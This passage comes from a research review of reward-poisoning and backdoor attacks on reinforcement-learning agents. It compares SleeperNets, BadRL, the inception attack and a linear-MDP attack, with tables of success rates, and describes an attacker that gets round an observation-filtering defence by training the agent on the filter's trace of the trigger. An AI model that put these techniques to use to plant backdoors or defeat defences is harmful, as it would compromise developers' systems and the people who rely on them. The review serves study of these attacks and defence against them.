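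Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues adapt the two stages to linear MDPs, again with T₁ = √T and a budget of order T^(3/4). Here the attacker must also estimate how an action affects later rewards. In the first stage, the attacker uses the states that the learner reaches to estimate the future value of each action in the invented environment, and subtracts this from the false rewards. Once the learner follows π†, the attacker observes that policy's true returns from each state and uses them to estimate how much better each alternative could be. The attacker then sets penalties large enough to cover the estimate and its uncertainty. To keep all rewards between 0 and 1, the attacker replaces the single large correction with small ones spread over many later steps.

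This result depends on more assumptions than the theorem for known environments. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume that the first stage succeeds, that a suitable schedule of corrections exists, and that the learner's regret stays low after the switch between stages. When the procedure fails, it labels the environment unattackable, but they note that another attack might still work.

The constants are also large. The upper limit on the attack's total change to rewards is proportional to d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · T^(3/4). With d = 10 features, H = 10 steps per episode and S = 20 states, this is lower than the total from changing every reward by the maximum of 1 only when T, the number of episodes, exceeds 10¹⁷. The formula describes how the total eventually grows, but it doesn't show that a small total change would be enough to attack a training run of realistic length.

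## Experiments: what happens when agents are trained on corrupted rewards

Neural networks don't always find the best policy under the rewards they receive, so an attack that works on paper can fail in training.

The first experiments suggested that constant rewards were enough to implant a backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues planted backdoors in agents that played six Atari games, using false rewards of only +1 and −1. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) also used constant rewards, but aimed to use fewer triggers. Its attacker chooses the states where the target action does the most damage and designs a separate trigger pattern for each one, so that learning the backdoor changes the network in much the same direction as learning the game. The paper reports successful attacks that poison 0.003% of training steps, about an eighth of Kiourti and colleagues' rate. In Breakout, the attack succeeded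 three times as often as the earlier one while showing the trained agent half as many triggers.

These gains came from the placement and design of the trigger. The Atari results gave no reason to think the false reward needed to vary. In the inception paper, Rathbun and colleagues note that Kiourti and colleagues' attack consistently achieves nearly 100% success on Atari games when rewards are unrestricted, but often falls short elsewhere.

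### Six environments with unrestricted rewards

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues tested constant and dynamic rewards on two Atari games and four other tasks. In Car Racing, the agent drives around a track. In Highway Merge, it must move left to make room for a vehicle joining the road. In Safety Car, a simulated robot drives to a goal past obstacles. The last task is trading Bitcoin at historical prices. All the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that collects a batch of experience, uses it to adjust the network's action probabilities and then discards it.

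The researchers measured attack success by recording an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to every observation in it, and averaging the probability that the agent would take the target action. They measured stealth by dividing the poisoned agent's return by that of a cleanly trained agent, capping the result at 100%. They ran each setting three times and reported the best setting for each attack. The constant attack in this table is Kiourti and colleagues' method without its option of forcing the agent's actions:

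| Environment | Target action | Poisoning rate | Constant: success | Constant: return | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Move right | 0.03% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.03% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet on a fall | 0.005% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% | 100% | 96.5% |
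| Car Racing | Turn right | 0.5% | 73.0% | 26.6% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 0.5% | 57.2% | 91.4% | 100% | 99.0% |

Constants do almost as well as SleeperNets in the top three rows, which include both Atari games. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the Bitcoin task is easy to attack because the agent can reverse a bad trade the next day. By contrast, merging right at the wrong moment can cause a crash, and a wrong turn can spin the racing car off the track.

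With only three runs per setting, some of these averages don't represent a typical run. The constant attack averaged 73.0% in Car Racing with a standard deviation of 46.7 percentage points, which is possible only if two runs came close to 100% and the third close to 19%. The attack also made the agent drive so badly that a developer would have been unlikely to deploy it.

BadRL did worse than the simpler constant attack in all six environments, with success rates from 0.2% in Highway Merge to 99.3% in Breakout. Rathbun and colleagues replaced BadRL's specially designed triggers with a fixed pattern, so this isn't a fair test of Cui and colleagues' full method. BadRL's failure in Highway Merge is also weak evidence about constant rewards, because that task has so few states worth targeting that the attack hardly poisoned anything.

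In all three attacks, the attacker kept checking how the agent responded to the trigger and paused poisoning while the success rate was 100%. SleeperNets reached that level early in most environments, so its actual poisoning rate fell to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in the Bitcoin task. Even the "static" attack therefore timed its poisoning according to the learner's progress, although the size of its false rewards never changed.

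### Which part of the attack matters

SleeperNets differs from the constant attack in three ways: it subtracts the agent's expected future return (fully at α = 1, not at all at α = 0), it edits episodes after they finish, and it corrects the reward on the step before the trigger. This table compares success rates at equal values of c:

| Environment | c | Constant attack | SleeperNets, α = 0 | SleeperNets, α = 0.5 | SleeperNets, α = 1 |
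|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 5 | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.1 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 1 | 86.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 10 | 73.0% | 22.3% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Highway Merge | 10 | 4.3% | 83.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |

Subtracting the future value clearly matters in Car Racing. Without it, SleeperNets achieves 22.3%, which may be little more than how often the agent would turn right anyway. The constant attack's higher figure comes from agents that had largely stopped driving well. They had less future reward to lose, which may be why they responded to the trigger more readily.

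In Highway Merge, most of the improvement comes from the other two changes. With c = 10, success rises from 4.3% to 83.5% even at α = 0, where the attacker subtracts no future value. With c = 40 and α = 0, it reaches 100%. The 100% in the main comparison appears to come from this setting, since no run with α above 0 averaged that much. In Safety Car, the published return and its standard deviation also match a run with α = 0. The headline result for dynamic rewards therefore didn't depend on subtracting future value in at least one of the six environments, and probably two.

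The counterexample M1 doesn't seem to explain why the constant attack fails in Highway Merge. In Rathbun and colleagues' later tests of this environment, true rewards are never negative and a trained agent earns about 15 per episode. If the earlier tests used the same reward scale, with γ = 0.99, then at c = 20 an agent that obeys the trigger by merging right gains 40 immediately and loses at most about 15 in later true reward and 10 in later bonuses. The target action would therefore be the best choice by a wide margin, yet the constant attack succeeded only 11.4% of the time.

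The agent apparently failed to learn the policy that its rewards favoured. One possible reason is that a penalty of −20 lowers the return of every earlier step in the episode, even though those steps did nothing to cause it. SleeperNets' correction on the preceding step cancels this effect. Editing episodes afterwards could also help, because the agent never crashes in training from obeying the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues credit the improvement to the attacker's view of whole episodes, but every SleeperNets run included both changes, so the results don't separate their effects.

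Increasing the constant or the poisoning rate helped only up to a point. In Highway Merge, the constant attack's success levelled off at about 57% between c = 40 and c = 50. With c fixed at 40, Rathbun and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate. In their table of these results the labels of the two constant attacks appear to be swapped, but their text makes clear which is which:

| Poisoning rate | Constant: success | Constant: return | SleeperNets (α = 0): success | SleeperNets (α = 0): return |
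|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 5.0% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 57.2% | 88.7% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 73.0% | 82.4% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 2.5% | 92.1% | 89.1% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 64.8% | 99.9% | 77.4% |

The constant attack needed ten times as many triggers as SleeperNets to pass 90%, and the agent lost about a tenth of its return. At 5%, both attacks did visible damage.

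Full cancellation (α = 1) wasn't always enough either, although in theory it works with any positive c. With c = 5 in Highway Merge, success averaged 33.5% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which means that one run succeeded completely and two failed. When the bonus is small, a network can fail to learn it or learn it too slowly.

Rathbun and colleagues did not test a frozen version of their dynamic rewards, which would have been the best way to separate the effect of varying the reward by state from the effect of updating it as the agent learns. In theory, frozen rewards install the same final behaviour, but whether a neural network would learn it as easily is an open question. Frozen rewards can mislead the agent early in training, and a network might get stuck in the poor behaviour it learns then.

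### Rewards held within the true range

In the inception paper, Rathbun and colleagues repeated the comparison but restricted every attacker to false rewards between the lowest and highest true rewards it had seen so far. They kept four of the earlier environments and added the Atari games Frogger and Pacman, as well as CAGE-2, in which the agent defends a computer network. They trained five agents for each setting and tested each agent over 100 episodes. The constant attack could now also force the agent to take the target action on some triggered steps. They set c = 100 for this attack so that, after the limit was applied, it always used the highest or lowest reward allowed.

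The last column shows the inception attack, which also replaces recorded actions with the target action:

| Environment | Target action | Poisoning rate | Constant | Dynamic | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
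| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

The dynamic attack's success in Highway Merge fell from 100% to 1.5%, even with twenty times as many triggers. The low figures for Q\*bert may also overstate the attacks' success, because an agent choosing at random among the game's six actions would move right about 17% of the time. At the lower poisoning rate of 0.1%, the constant attack scored 15.4% in Q\*bert and the dynamic attack scored 20.0%.

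Under the limit, the dynamic attack did better in Q\*bert and Safety Car, while the constant attack was slightly ahead in Frogger and CAGE-2, where both failed. The attacks also differ in when the attacker edits the data and whether it forces actions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward rule.

The environments differ mostly in how much harm a single target action does. In Breakout, the player can often stand still for several frames without harm. The robot in Safety Car accelerates weakly, so one wrong burst of power changes little. In Frogger, a step backwards can end the attempt at once. This pattern fits the calculation that in-range rewards can outweigh only a limited loss of future reward, and that an action the agent can quickly undo is easier to implant.

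Rathbun and colleagues give three reasons why Highway Merge is so hard to attack. Its rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't penalize the agent for disobeying. A crash ends the episode, so the agent loses all later reward. Agents also learn the task quickly, in a run of only 100,000 steps, which leaves less time for them to learn the backdoor. They suggest that designers might build such features into an environment as protection. They are less sure about CAGE-2, but suspect that it matters that there are many actions and that doing nothing is a poor choice in every state.

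In Frogger, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.3% reduced the constant attack's success rate from 44.0% to 4.4% and the dynamic attack's from 45.9% to 0.0%. The standard deviations at the lower rate were around 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Rathbun and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the theory offers a possible reason. If in-range rewards can't make "move down" worthwhile, the best policy under the false rewards is to ignore the trigger, and an agent that sees more triggered examples learns this sooner. The agents trained at the 0.1% rate may not have finished learning to ignore it.

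The inception attack depends on altering the recorded actions. When the researchers left them unchanged in CAGE-2, success fell from 93.2% to below 5%. The attack also depends on how well the attacker can judge which actions are good. In Highway Merge, success reached 93.4% with action values learned in advance, compared with 61.6% when the attacker had to learn them during the victim's training. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing advance knowledge with estimates made during training, but it concerns which recorded actions to change and doesn't test a fixed reward table.

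In Q\*bert, the attack had a success rate of 98.3% with only 0.03% of steps poisoned (4,500 of 15 million), but 21.1% with 0.01% poisoned. It also succeeded about 90% of the time against a deep Q-network, once the attacker poisoned old experience each time the network reused it. A careful developer might notice such attacks because they can slow training and lower the agent's score. Training the attacker's own network slowed the simulation to 730 steps per second, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets. In Pacman, with 0.1% of steps poisoned, the inception-poisoned agents averaged 457 points, compared with 585 under the dynamic attack.

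Rathbun and colleagues also tested a defence by Bharti and colleagues (2022) that filters the agent's observations and ignores rewards. The defender finds the main patterns in a set of clean observations and filters out whatever doesn't fit them, which should remove the trigger. Against the original trigger in Q\*bert, the filter cut attack success to 18% while the agent kept playing well. The attacker then ran the same filter, found that it left a visible trace of the trigger, and trained the agent to respond to that trace instead. No setting of the filter could then stop the backdoor while keeping the agent playing well.

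### Testing the prediction of which environments resist

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested whether their convex program, which determines if an attacker can install a policy with a limited total budget, predicts what happens in training. The program requires linear rewards and transitions, which few realistic tasks have. The researchers therefore used contrastive representation learning (CTRL), a method that trains a neural network to produce features in which a task is approximately linear.

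The experiments used three control tasks and, in an appendix, a small grid game called FrozenLake. The target policies for the control tasks came from training agents on altered rewards. The aim was for Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot meant to run forwards, to run backwards, for the car in MountainCar to climb the wrong hill, and for the Pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright.

CTRL gives different features each time it runs. For each task, the researchers repeated it, stopping some runs early, until they had 100 learned models that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as resistant. They then attacked a learner in each model for up to 20,000 episodes and judged the outcome in two ways. The first was whether the attacker's total spending grew more slowly than a straight line fitted to its early spending. The second was whether the learner ended up behaving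 as the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of models in which each measure agreed with the program:

| Task | Vulnerable: spending | Vulnerable: behaviour | Resistant: spending | Resistant: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

Agreement is high, but some measures provide stronger evidence than others. An attacker who spent 1 unit per episode at first and 0.9 ever after would pass the spending test, even though total spending would still grow in proportion to training time. In the behaviour test on Pendulum, a successful attack is strong evidence, because an agent is unlikely to hold the pole within 5 degrees of the target by accident. For the same reason, a failed attack there proves little. On FrozenLake, a failed attack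 is more informative than a successful one, because it means that the agent still learned its real task. An attack counts as successful if the agent doesn't reach the goal, which would also be true of an agent that had learned nothing.

The results for vulnerable models are stronger evidence than those for resistant models, because they show that the theorem's attack works in practice against learners with approximate models. For resistant models, the program finds no rewards that make the target policy optimal without lasting corruption, so an attack built from its solution should fail almost by construction. That failure doesn't show that other attacks would also fail.

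An attack designed without the program would be a better test. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use one as a baseline, the adaptive target attack from Xu and Singh (2025). Xu and Singh judge an attack by its total change to the rewards, its largest single change, and the average distance between the victim's actions and the target actions. But the agreement rates in the table come only from the program's attack.

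The researchers also tracked total reward corruption and policy distance over time for two learners, LSVI-UCB and a version of CTRL. They measured policy distance by comparing the weights of the learner's network with those of the target network. In vulnerable models, total corruption levelled off and the learner's network moved towards the target network. In resistant models, total corruption kept growing at a steady or rising rate and the networks stayed far apart. Two networks with very different weights can behave identically, so a large distance is weak evidence that an attack failed.

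Each verdict applies to the learned model, since every task produced 100 models of each kind. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion of the theorem that the guarantee may not hold for the original environment, but their conclusion describes the program as predicting attack success there. A developer who ran CTRL once and got a "resistant" verdict would have learned only about that set of features.

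With early stopping, a learner might also ignore the attacker's target because its features are too poorly trained for it to learn much of any behaviour. In FrozenLake, agents in 93% of the resistant models reached the true goal, which is some evidence against this explanation. But in the three control tasks, an agent can count as resistant under the behaviour measure without doing its real task well.

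### Adaptive attackers and physical robots

Few experiments on neural networks change only whether the attacker adapts. The 2025 study of in-context reinforcement learning, which found adaptive attackers more harmful, comes close. Its learner is a trained model that picks up a new task from the history of actions and rewards in its input, without updating its weights. However, the attackers aimed only to reduce the learner's reward, not to install a particular policy. An attacker can reduce reward in many ways, so the result doesn't show that an attacker must adapt to implant a chosen policy.

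Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. An exception is *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which demonstrates a backdoor on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. On a physical robot, the attacker can alter only some of what the agent senses, a problem that simulated attacks can ignore. The paper's method uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to design triggers that an attacker can print, and it outperformed earlier backdoor attacks on the robot. Neither this demonstration nor the simulation studies document a reward-poisoning attack on a system in everyday use.
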